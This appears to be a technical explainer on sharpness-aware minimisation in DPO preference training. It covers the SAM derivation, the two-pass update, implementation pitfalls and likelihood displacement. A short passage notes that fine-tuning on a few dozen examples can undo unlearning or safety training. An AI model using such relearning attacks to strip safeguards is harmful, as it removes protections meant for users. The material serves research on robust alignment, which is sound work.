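# Sharpness-aware and worst-case perturbation methods in preference-based language model alignment

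## Preference training and sharpness-aware minimisation

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the kind of answer that people judge better. It follows pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a general method for training neural networks that dates from 2020 and was first shown to work on image classifiers. A model's loss measures how badly it fits its training data. SAM lowers the highest loss that any small change to the model's weights could produce, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Since 2025 researchers have combined the two methods, chiefly by applying SAM to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form of preference training.

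### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where $y_w$ was judged better than $y_l$.

To learn from such judgements, developers need a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

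$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, a fact that DPO later uses.

The older route from pairs to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Scores are trustworthy only for responses that resemble the reward model's training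 data, so the second stage carries a penalty for drifting away:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken just before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

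Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

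$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between them, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the pairs and the two models' probabilities:

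$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the preferred response's gain in log-probability over the reference model and the rejected response's gain. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for drift remains in the loss through the reference model.

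DPO training normally starts with the model equal to its reference, so every margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 3 and lowers the rejected response's by 7. The gap is 10, the margin is 1, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.31. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of only 2 would give the same margin, which is why a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. For a given $\beta$, the loss depends only on the gap, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it would also be 0.31 if the preferred response's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected response's by 15, even though the preferred response would have become less likely.

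The gradient of the loss, the direction in which it increases fastest as the model's parameters change, is similarly simple. Each pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. A pair that the model orders as labelled, with a margin of 2, gets a weight of 0.12, while one that it orders the other way, with a margin of $-2$, gets 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. But if an annotator swapped the two responses by mistake and the model ranks them correctly, the mislabelled pair gets more weight than the pairs the model orders as labelled.

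### Sharpness and the SAM objective

In a simple example, a model has a single weight, and the curve of its loss against that weight has two valleys. One is narrow, with its floor at a loss of 0.10, and moving the weight a distance $d$ from the floor adds $50d^2$ to the loss. The other is wide, with its floor at 0.20, and the same move adds only $0.5d^2$. Ordinary training would settle in the narrow valley if it could search the whole curve, because the floor there is lower. But shifting the weight by 0.1 raises the loss there from 0.10 to 0.60, while the same shift in the wide valley raises it from 0.20 to 0.205.

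Sharpness is how much the loss can increase when the weights move a small distance. A language model has billions of weights, so they can move in billions of independent directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature along all of them, and its large eigenvalues correspond to the directions in which the loss curves upward most sharply.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the picture into a training objective. For weights $\theta$ and a training loss $L$, SAM solves

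$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho}\; L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The inner maximum looks for the most harmful perturbation $\epsilon$ no longer than the radius $\rho$. The outer minimum chooses weights for which even that perturbation does little damage. Adding and subtracting $L(\theta)$ splits the objective into two parts:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) = \Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta)\Big] + L(\theta)$$

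The bracketed term is the sharpness and the last term is the ordinary loss. SAM minimises their sum, and the radius determines how much weight sharpness gets. In the two-valley example, a radius of 0.1 favours the wide valley, whose worst loss is 0.205 against 0.60 for the narrow one. A radius of 0.01 favours the narrow valley, whose worst loss is 0.105 against 0.200. The preference switches at a radius of about 0.045, so a claim that somebody "used SAM" means little without the radius. For large networks, practical SAM approximates the inner maximum with one extra gradient computation per step.

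The search for flat minima predates SAM. Foret and colleagues trace it to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1995, and say that earlier measures of sharpness were hard to compute and differentiate. They based SAM on a theorem that, with high probability, a model's expected loss on new data is at most its worst training loss within a given radius of its weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to that radius. Because this is only an upper bound, a sharp model can still do well, and whether flat minima generalise better remains in dispute.

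SAM's early results on images were strong. On ImageNet classification, it cut the error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%. On the smaller CIFAR image datasets, SAM still did better when Foret and colleagues trained the ordinary runs for twice as many epochs to make up for SAM's extra computation. They also checked on one network whether SAM reached a flatter minimum, and found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ended near 24 with ordinary training and near 1 with SAM.

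### SAM on language models before preference training

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (Bahri, Mobahi and Tay, 2021) then applied the method to language, fine-tuning T5, a Google text-to-text model, in four sizes from 77 million to 3 billion weights. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose at every size: from 75.3 to 78.5 for the 250-million-weight model and from 87.2 to 89.1 for the largest. Exact-match accuracy on the TriviaQA question set rose from 15.3% to 17.4% for the 250-million-weight model. Gains were often larger with only part of the training data. Using a quarter of each batch to find the perturbation kept the slowdown to about 25%.

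Bahri and colleagues tested old models on supervised tasks with known answers, and the evidence is weaker than it looks in the tables. They ran each experiment once and reported the best checkpoint separately for each task and metric, which makes small differences look more convincing than they are. Scores on individual tasks also fell in some cases. The 800-million-weight model lost more than four points on CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, while its average rose by 0.3.

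In pretraining, however, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that plain SAM usually gave worse validation results than AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, even though each SAM step takes more compute. They name fine-tuning as the notable exception and point out that it moves the weights only a short way. Preference training is a form of fine-tuning, so the 2021 results are the closer precedent.

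More recent work suggests that validation loss may not show SAM's benefit. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, started with a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and continued training it for another 50 billion, using SAM in one run and AdamW in the other. After later fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version lost 31% less of its earlier ability than the AdamW version. After compression of the weights to 4 bits, it lost 40% less. In their smaller models, SAM's loss before fine-tuning or compression was similar to AdamW's or slightly worse. Flatness helped once these steps changed the weights, as the objective would lead one to expect. This use of SAM differs from its use in preference training, where SAM acts during the alignment stage itself.

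### Worst cases over the weights and over the data

Papers on preference training use "robust" and "worst-case" for two different things, and the formulas look confusingly alike. SAM's worst case is over the weights. The other is over the preference data, and its general name is distributionally robust optimisation. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, set the two next to each other. Slightly rewritten, for a training distribution $P$ of preference pairs, they are:

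$$\text{data side:}\quad \min_{\theta} \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P)\le \eta} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, Q) \qquad\qquad \text{weight side:}\quad \min_{\theta} \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon;\, P)$$

Data-side methods keep the model fixed and vary the mixture of preference pairs within a distance $\eta$ of the real one. They suit a developer who fears that users' preferences will differ from the annotators'. Weight-side methods keep the pairs fixed and perturb the model's weights, which is useful if the developer fears that the trained behaviour depends on an exact setting of those weights.

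*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods on the data side. KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. WDPO penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, whereas the corresponding penalty in SAM is on the gradient with respect to the weights. The paper also uses $\rho$ for its data-side distance, so a value of 0.005 in its results is not a guide to choosing SAM's radius. On a 3-billion-weight Llama model, KLDPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 0.55 to 0.74. The 8-billion-weight model also improved on IFEval, but its score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower.

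Even among data-side methods, the term "worst-case" is used inconsistently. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, Dr. DPO, as optimising against worst-case pairs, but the loss gives high-loss pairs less weight because they are the most likely to be mislabelled. For the two pairs from earlier, with margins of 2 and $-2$, plain DPO gives the wrongly ordered pair about 7 times as much weight in the gradient as the other. With the temperature of each method set to 1, KLDPO raises that ratio to about 55 and Dr. DPO lowers it to 1. KLDPO's weighting helps if the wrongly ordered pair reflects a neglected group of users, while Dr. DPO's helps if it reflects a careless annotator.

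SAM does neither of these things directly. It leaves the mixture of pairs unchanged, so developers can combine it with a data-side method, as Yang and colleagues do. A further variant, in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), perturbs the policy (the language model being trained) during RLHF so that its behaviour survives later fine-tuning. From here on, the subject is the weight-side worst case, and data-side methods appear only as alternatives or complements.

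### Why researchers brought SAM to preference training

Noisy labels were one reason to try SAM in preference training, since people disagree about which answer is better and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues swapped the two responses in some of the pairs for a film-review task and found that DPO learned more slowly with 10% and 30% of pairs flipped. With 40% flipped it did markedly worse, and lowering $\beta$ did not restore its performance. SAM had already done well with noisy labels in image classification. When Foret and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on clean test images and SAM reached 93.4%. The comparison with preference data is loose, however, because with ten classes the correct label can remain the most common one even under heavy random noise, while a preference pair has only two possible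 labels, so flipping 50% of pairs leaves no information for any optimiser to recover.

Brittle safety behaviour was another motivation. A model can refuse harmful requests on the benchmark its developers used but comply on a different one, or lose its safety training after a little more fine-tuning. The second failure is a more natural fit for SAM, because further fine-tuning moves the weights. It motivated the earliest of the main works, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, February 2025), which studied how to remove hazardous or private knowledge from a trained model. Fan, Jia and colleagues started from negative preference optimisation, a loss that takes the form of a preference objective but has only rejected responses, which are the text to forget. They observed that one epoch of fine-tuning on as few as 20 to 60 of the forgotten examples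 could bring the knowledge back, and they treated that attack as the inner maximum in SAM.

A year later, Yang and colleagues applied SAM to full preference pairs in ShaPO, published at ICML 2026. They argue that cleaning or reweighting the data is not enough to make a model robust, because a sharp loss surface amplifies the remaining noise. ShaPO perturbs only a small set of weights that a probe links to safety, and it works with either the DPO loss or reward model scores.

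The remaining motive is specific to DPO. As the worked example showed, the margin can grow while the preferred response loses probability. This effect, called likelihood displacement, often occurs in real training runs. Luo, Deng and colleagues link it to high-curvature directions of the loss in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026). They propose logits-SAM, which perturbs only the output layer, the last weight matrix in the model. They say their work is, to their knowledge, the first to analyse and apply SAM in DPO. ShaPO also applies SAM to the DPO loss and became public at nearly the same time, so their claim to be first is safer for the analysis than for the application.

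## The two-pass update on a DPO loss

For a model with billions of weights, finding the exact maximum in SAM's objective would be a hard optimisation problem, and training would have to solve it at every step. The practical algorithm instead computes two gradients, one per pass. The first pass finds an approximate worst perturbation, and the second computes, at the perturbed weights, the gradient used for the update.

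### Deriving the perturbation

For a small perturbation, a first-order expansion treats the loss surface as a straight slope:

$$L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \epsilon^{\top}\nabla L(\theta)$$

Only the last term depends on $\epsilon$. Among all vectors no longer than $\rho$, the one with the largest dot product with the gradient points the same way as the gradient and has length exactly $\rho$:

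$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}$$

This is the normalised perturbation. If the loss were linear, this perturbation would raise it by $\rho\|\nabla L\|$. Foret and colleagues derive a more general formula for other norms. If the limit applied to each weight separately, for example, every weight would move by $\rho$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. They found that the Euclidean norm typically worked best.

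The approximation can miss the worst point within the radius, even for a loss with only two weights. Let $L = 50a^2 + 0.5b^2$, which combines the curvatures of the narrow and wide valleys from earlier. At $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, the loss is 0.505 and both components of the gradient are 1. With a radius of 0.1, the formula moves each weight by about 0.07, which raises the loss to 0.90. The true worst point has a loss of 1.11 and lies almost entirely along $a$, the steeply curved direction, from the starting point. The formula misses it because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, which is the same in both directions.

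### From the perturbation to the update

Because $\epsilon$ depends on $\theta$, the exact gradient of $L(\theta + \epsilon(\theta))$ has an extra term for how the perturbation changes with the weights. Computing this term requires Hessian-vector products. Foret and colleagues drop it to save time, and in an early experiment, to their surprise, including it made results worse. The remaining term is the gradient at the perturbed weights, $\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)$, which the algorithm applies to the original weights.

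The derivation alone doesn't explain why it helps to update the weights with a gradient computed at a different point. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, offer a geometric explanation. They find that the second gradient usually points more closely toward the worst nearby point than the first does, so stepping the opposite way moves the weights away from it more directly. In the two-weight example, the first gradient is at 45 degrees to the steeply curved direction, the second is at about 8 degrees, and the true worst point lies at about 5.

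They also prove a version of this for a loss that is locally quadratic and curves upward in every direction. Beyond a certain distance from the current weights, the loss is higher along the second gradient than along the first, though at very short distances the first is still the steepest way up. The proof also shows that some directions in the plane of the two gradients are better than SAM's. In their plots of a ResNet-18 image classifier, SAM's direction was often inaccurate, and its quality varied a good deal during training. Taking several ascent steps before computing the final gradient can make the direction worse, because the path curves away from the starting point. Their method, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions in a plane and moves the weights away from the direction where it is highest.

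So SAM takes steps that tend to reduce the worst loss within the radius, but it doesn't strictly minimise that loss. How well the steps work depends on the local shape of the loss.

### The full procedure

For DPO with every weight perturbed, one training step looks like this:

```
given: trainable weights θ, frozen reference model π_ref,
       β, radius ρ, AdamW

for each batch of pairs (x, y_w, y_l):

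    ref_gap = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)   # once, no gradient

    define loss(θ):
        gap = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) − ref_gap
        return batch mean of −log σ(β · gap)

    # first pass
    g1 = gradient of loss at θ

    # perturb
    saved = copy of θ
    θ = θ + ρ · g1 / (‖g1‖ + tiny constant)
    clear g1

    # second pass: same batch, same dropout pattern
    g2 = gradient of loss at θ

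    # restore, then update
    θ = saved
    clip g2, if the recipe uses clipping
    θ = AdamW step from θ with g2
    clear g2
```

The length $\|g_1\|$ is computed over all trainable weights together, so layers with large gradients receive most of the perturbation. The tiny constant prevents division by zero, and Yang and colleagues include one in ShaPO. The second pass roughly doubles the computation per step.

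AdamW receives only the second-pass gradients and keeps running averages of them and their squares. Its weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, acts on the restored weights. *(Adaptive) SAM Optimizer*, a PyTorch wrapper that adds SAM to any standard optimiser, recommends using the first-pass loss for training statistics. The second-pass loss is higher by design, so comparing it with the loss of an ordinary DPO run would make SAM look worse than it is.

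Both passes normally use the same batch, since the perturbation is the worst one for those pairs. Optax, an optimiser library for the JAX framework, also lets users choose other batches, though according to its documentation using the same one is usually fine. In one of the library's two modes, a single call performs the whole SAM step. In the other, calls alternate between perturbing and updating, so a training loop that fetches new data before each call would perturb on one batch and update on the next. This differs from the algorithm above, and half of the calls make no lasting change to the model.

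The reference model is never perturbed. Its log-probabilities enter the DPO loss as fixed numbers, and the sample code from Rafailov and colleagues takes them as inputs. The second pass can reuse the values from the first, and developers can compute them for the whole dataset before training starts. Setups that store the trained model and its reference as one shared network risk computing the reference's log-probabilities from perturbed weights, which cancels part of the perturbation's effect. At the first training step, the two models are identical, so the whole effect cancels and the second-pass loss stays at exactly $\log 2$. A correct implementation with a modest radius should give a higher value.

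### What the update does to one pair

The effect of the two-pass update on a single preference pair is calculated here from the definitions of DPO and SAM, not taken from published measurements.

Let $\Delta$ be the gap inside the margin, so that $m = \beta\Delta$ and $L = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla\Delta$$

The factor $\beta\sigma(-m)$ is a positive number, so dividing by the gradient's length removes it:

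$$\epsilon = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla\Delta}{\|\nabla\Delta\|}, \qquad m(\theta+\epsilon) \approx m - \beta\rho\,\|\nabla\Delta\|$$

The perturbation points in the direction where the gap falls fastest. For a single pair, neither $\beta$ nor the current margin affects the perturbation.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 10, the length of $\nabla\Delta$ is 50 and the radius is 0.05. The perturbation lowers the gap by $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$, so the margin falls from 1 to 0.75 and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.387. The pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, rises from 0.269 to 0.321. The second pass therefore gives the pair 19% more weight than ordinary DPO would, as if the model had learned it less well.

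Raising $\beta$ while keeping the radius $\rho$ fixed also makes SAM act more strongly on the margins. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 2, the margin is again 1, but the perturbation lowers it by 1.25 instead of 0.25. The model would then order the pair wrongly in the second pass, with a margin of $-0.25$.

The second gradient differs from the first in two ways, which are visible when it is written out:

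$$\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon) = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-m(\theta+\epsilon)\big)\,\nabla\Delta(\theta+\epsilon)$$

The pair's weight has changed, and so has $\nabla\Delta$, because the second pass evaluates it at different model weights. If the gap were an exactly linear function of the model's weights, $\nabla\Delta$ would be the same everywhere and SAM would only lengthen the gradient. AdamW would almost cancel a steady 19% increase in every component of the gradient, because it divides each component by a running estimate of its recent size. SAM can therefore change a DPO run with AdamW substantially only by changing the pairs' relative weights or the gradient's direction.

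How pairs compare depends on whether each one has its own perturbation. If each does, and each margin falls by 0.25 as in the example, the weights change as follows:

| Margin before perturbation | Pair weight, first pass | Pair weight, second pass | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.905 | 3% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.562 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.321 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 28% |

A badly ordered pair already has nearly the maximum weight of 1, so its weight increases little. The largest relative increases are for pairs that the model orders as labelled, which slightly reduces the dominance of badly ordered pairs, including any that an annotator mislabelled. Luo and colleagues write the SAM objective in this form, with a separate worst perturbation for every training example. The procedure above uses one perturbation for the whole batch, so the pattern in the table no longer holds.

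### The second-order expansion

The first-order expansion was enough to find $\epsilon$. Describing what SAM penalises takes one more term. With $H$ for the Hessian and $\hat g = \nabla L/\|\nabla L\|$ for the gradient's direction, substituting the normalised perturbation gives

$$L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\| + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\hat g^{\top} H\,\hat g$$

SAM therefore lowers the ordinary loss, the length of the gradient, and the curvature along the gradient. For the single pair, with a linear gap, the gradient term is 0.067 and the curvature term is 0.006, which together account for nearly all of the actual rise of 0.074. The gradient term is about eleven times as large as the curvature term because the radius is small and the pair still has a substantial gradient. Halving the radius would halve the gradient term but quarter the curvature term.

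Yang and colleagues give a similar expansion for ShaPO but write the last term with $\lambda_{\max}$, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the curvature along the perturbation only if the gradient points in the most curved direction. In the two-weight example, the largest eigenvalue is 100, while the curvature along the gradient is 50.5. Their formula gives a loss of 1.15, compared with 0.90 at the point SAM reaches and 1.11 at the true worst point. The formula is an upper bound on the worst loss for a locally quadratic surface, but it doesn't imply that a single SAM step reduces the largest eigenvalue.

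### Two sources of curvature in DPO

The DPO loss is a logistic function of the gap, and the gap is a complicated function of the model's weights. Differentiating twice separates the curvature that comes from each. For one pair,

$$H = \underbrace{\beta^2\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla\Delta\,\nabla\Delta^{\top}}_{\text{from the logistic loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla^2\Delta}_{\text{from the log-probabilities}}$$

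The Hessian for a batch is the average over its pairs.

The logistic part is never negative, and for one pair it has curvature only along $\nabla\Delta$. Its size in the example is $0.01 \times 0.197 \times 2500$, or about 4.9. It is largest when the margin is 0, where the same pair would give 6.25. If training raised the margin to 4 and left $\nabla\Delta$ unchanged, this part would fall to 0.44. The loss would be much flatter along that direction, even though the gap would be just as sensitive to changes in the model's weights. A smaller Hessian at the end of DPO training may therefore reflect only larger margins.

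The second part depends on how the log-probabilities themselves curve. The reference model contributes nothing to it, since its log-probabilities are constants, and so

$$\nabla^2\Delta = \nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses enter the DPO loss with opposite signs. When only the output layer changes, the log-probability of any fixed response is a concave function of the weights, meaning it never curves upward. The preferred response therefore adds upward curvature to the loss, and the rejected response adds downward curvature. Supervised fine-tuning has only upward curvature in this case. When all the layers change, the rest of the network also contributes curvature, and either response can add curvature in either direction.

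This split also explains the two changes in the second gradient, which to first order equals the first gradient plus $\rho H\hat g$. For a single pair, the logistic part of $H$ raises the pair's weight by about 18%, close to the exact 19%, and only the log-probability part can change the gradient's direction.

Singh and colleagues used a comparable split to explain why SAM did poorly in pretraining. They separated how the loss depends on the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, from how the logits depend on the weights. They found that SAM on language models acted mainly through the statistics of the logits and did less to improve the geometry of the function the network computes. They call this spurious sharpness minimisation. Their split differs from the one for DPO because $\nabla^2\Delta$ already contains the curvature of the step from logits to probabilities.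 The same problem can still arise in DPO, because its loss can also become flat through its outermost function alone.

### What normalisation does in a batch

Badly ordered pairs have the largest weights in the DPO gradient, so they most influence the direction of a perturbation shared by the whole batch.

Suppose a batch contains the two pairs from earlier, with margins of $-2$ and 2 and weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose also that each pair's $\nabla\Delta$ has length 50 and that the two are orthogonal, so changing one gap doesn't affect the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the shared perturbation lowers the first margin by 0.248 and the second by only 0.034, whereas perturbing each pair separately would lower its margin by 0.25. In the second pass both weights rise by about 3%, so their ratio hardly changes and the slight evening-out in the table disappears. If the first pair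 is mislabelled, the labelling mistake determines the direction of almost the whole perturbation. Pairs can also conflict, so that a perturbation that lowers one margin raises another.

Normalisation has its clearest effect on a saturated pair, one whose margin is so large that its gradient has nearly vanished. At a margin of 8, the pair's weight is 0.0003 and its gradient has a length of about 0.0017, compared with 1.34 at a margin of 1. If the pair is alone in the batch, the perturbation still has length 0.05 and lowers the margin by 0.25. Multiplying the raw gradient by 0.05, without normalising, would lower the margin by about 0.0004. The second gradient is not normalised and remains tiny, so the pair contributes very little to the update.

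When every pair in a batch is saturated, the direction of a full-length perturbation depends on small differences between tiny gradients, and numerical noise can influence it. The constant in the denominator can also shorten the perturbation. With a gradient of length 0.0017, a constant of $10^{-12}$ has no visible effect, but a constant of 0.001 would shorten the perturbation by more than a third.

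Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared SAM with and without the division by gradient length and found that the division has two benefits. The first is stability. In the narrow valley from earlier, where the curvature is 100, ordinary gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 0.02. They prove that normalised SAM also stays near the minimum at those learning rates, whatever the radius. By their formula, the unnormalised version with $\rho = 0.05$ diverges at any learning rate above 0.0033. The second benefit appears when many weight settings fit the training data equally well. In a matrix-recovery problem, ordinary gradient descent and unnormalised SAM stopped once they reached such a setting, while normalised SAM kept moving among the solutions and its test loss kept falling.

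However, normalised SAM never settles exactly at a minimum, because the perturbation doesn't shrink as the gradient does. These results are for plain gradient descent, so the learning-rate limits don't transfer to AdamW. Unlike the losses in those examples, DPO's loss has no minimum at a finite margin, since a larger margin always lowers the loss on a pair. The results are a good reason to keep the normalisation, but they can't be used to predict how a DPO run will end.

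AdamW also creates a mismatch because it rescales each weight's update separately, while the perturbation uses the Euclidean norm and treats all weights alike. Singh and colleagues argue for rescaling the perturbation too, and found that doing so reduced the spurious effect in pretraining.

The SAM update also depends on how a batch is divided among processors. Foret and colleagues compute a separate perturbation on each processor from its share of the batch and average only the second gradients. They report that SAM works better this way than with one shared perturbation. MosaicML's documentation, *Sharpness Aware Minimization (SAM)*, describes the same choice in the company's training software, where it also reduces communication between processors. A batch of 64 pairs therefore has two perturbations on two processors but sixteen on sixteen processors, each based on four pairs. As a result,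 two runs with identical settings use slightly different algorithms if they run on different numbers of processors.

The same choice arises with gradient accumulation, in which one processor works through a large batch in small pieces. A developer can go through all the pieces to find one perturbation and then go through them again to compute the gradient at the perturbed weights, or can compute a separate perturbation for each piece. Both methods are legitimate, but they produce different perturbations, so developers should report which one they used.

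### Common implementation errors

Many mistakes in SAM code raise no error message, and training continues with a different algorithm.

If the code doesn't restore the weights to $\theta$ before the optimiser acts, the update starts from $\theta + \epsilon$ and every step includes a move uphill. With AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which Luo and colleagues use for the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, one step moves the weights a total distance of roughly 0.05 at most. An unrestored perturbation with a radius of 0.05 is just as long and points straight up the gradient, so it can cancel the step's progress or even leave the loss higher than before. The SAM code in Towhee, an open-source machine-learning library, copies the saved weights back before the optimiser acts. Subtracting $\epsilon$ instead saves no memory if the code has to store $\epsilon$ anyway, and it can leave rounding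 errors. If each processor has its own perturbation, those errors differ between processors, and copies of the model that should be identical slowly drift apart.

**Different dropout in the two passes.** Dropout switches off a random part of the network during training. If the second pass uses a new random pattern, the perturbation is the worst case for the first pass's network, not the second's. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so a new pattern can shift the gap by about as much as the 2.5 in the example. Developers can turn dropout off or reset the random number generator before the second pass. Other components that change during a forward pass cause similar problems. The PyTorch wrapper and Optax both warn about batch normalisation, which stores running averages, although standard language models don't use it.

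Gradient clipping protects the model from extreme steps by shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length. Clipping the first gradient this way has no effect, because normalisation sets its length to $\rho$ anyway. The main risk is a training loop that clips only the first gradient, because the second is the one that changes the model. Clipping each component of the first gradient separately is worse, because it changes the perturbation's direction, and the PyTorch wrapper's instructions warn against any clipping that does this.

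PyTorch adds new gradients to old ones until the code clears them. If the code doesn't clear them between the two passes, AdamW receives $g_1 + g_2$ instead of $g_2$ alone. Training will look normal, but half of each update will come from the ordinary DPO gradient, $g_1$.

Rounding can erase most of the perturbation when weights are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language model training. A perturbation of length 0.05 spread over 2.8 billion weights changes each one by about one millionth on average. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.05 are about 0.0002 apart, so adding a millionth to such a weight has no effect. Some weights have much larger gradients and will still move. Storing the weights in 32-bit format avoids the rounding when adding $\epsilon$, but if the forward pass then converts them to bfloat16, most will round to the same values as before the perturbation.

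**Mishandling gradient scaling.** Training in the older float16 format usually multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. Normalisation cancels this factor in the perturbation, but the code must still divide the second gradient by it before clipping and updating. According to MosaicML's documentation, optimisers that request a second gradient through a callback function, as many SAM versions do, are usually incompatible with PyTorch's scaling tools. MosaicML wrote its own scaling code to avoid this problem.

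Two quick checks catch most of these errors. With the radius set to 0 and dropout off, a SAM run should match an ordinary DPO run up to numerical noise. With a small positive radius, the loss should rise between the first and second passes by roughly $\rho\|g_1\|$. In the single-pair example, this estimate is 0.067 and the actual rise is 0.074. A rise near zero suggests that rounding removed the perturbation or that the reference model moved with the trained one. A rise that fluctuates widely or is often negative suggests that the two passes used different dropout patterns or different data.

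## Curvature and the falling probability of preferred answers

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred response's probability during DPO, can be large. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measures it in Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless dialogue. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of the preferred responses by 11.90. The loss improved because the gap between the two grew by 14.45, but the preferred responses became roughly 150,000 times less likely.

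Once the probability of a preferred response starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) followed Llama-3-8B-Instruct through DPO training on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.99% lost more in the second. With the paper's alternative loss, SquaredPO, the share was 10.91%.

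Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" as a synonym, but strictly, squeezing is one proposed cause of displacement, and their argument for SAM depends on that cause.

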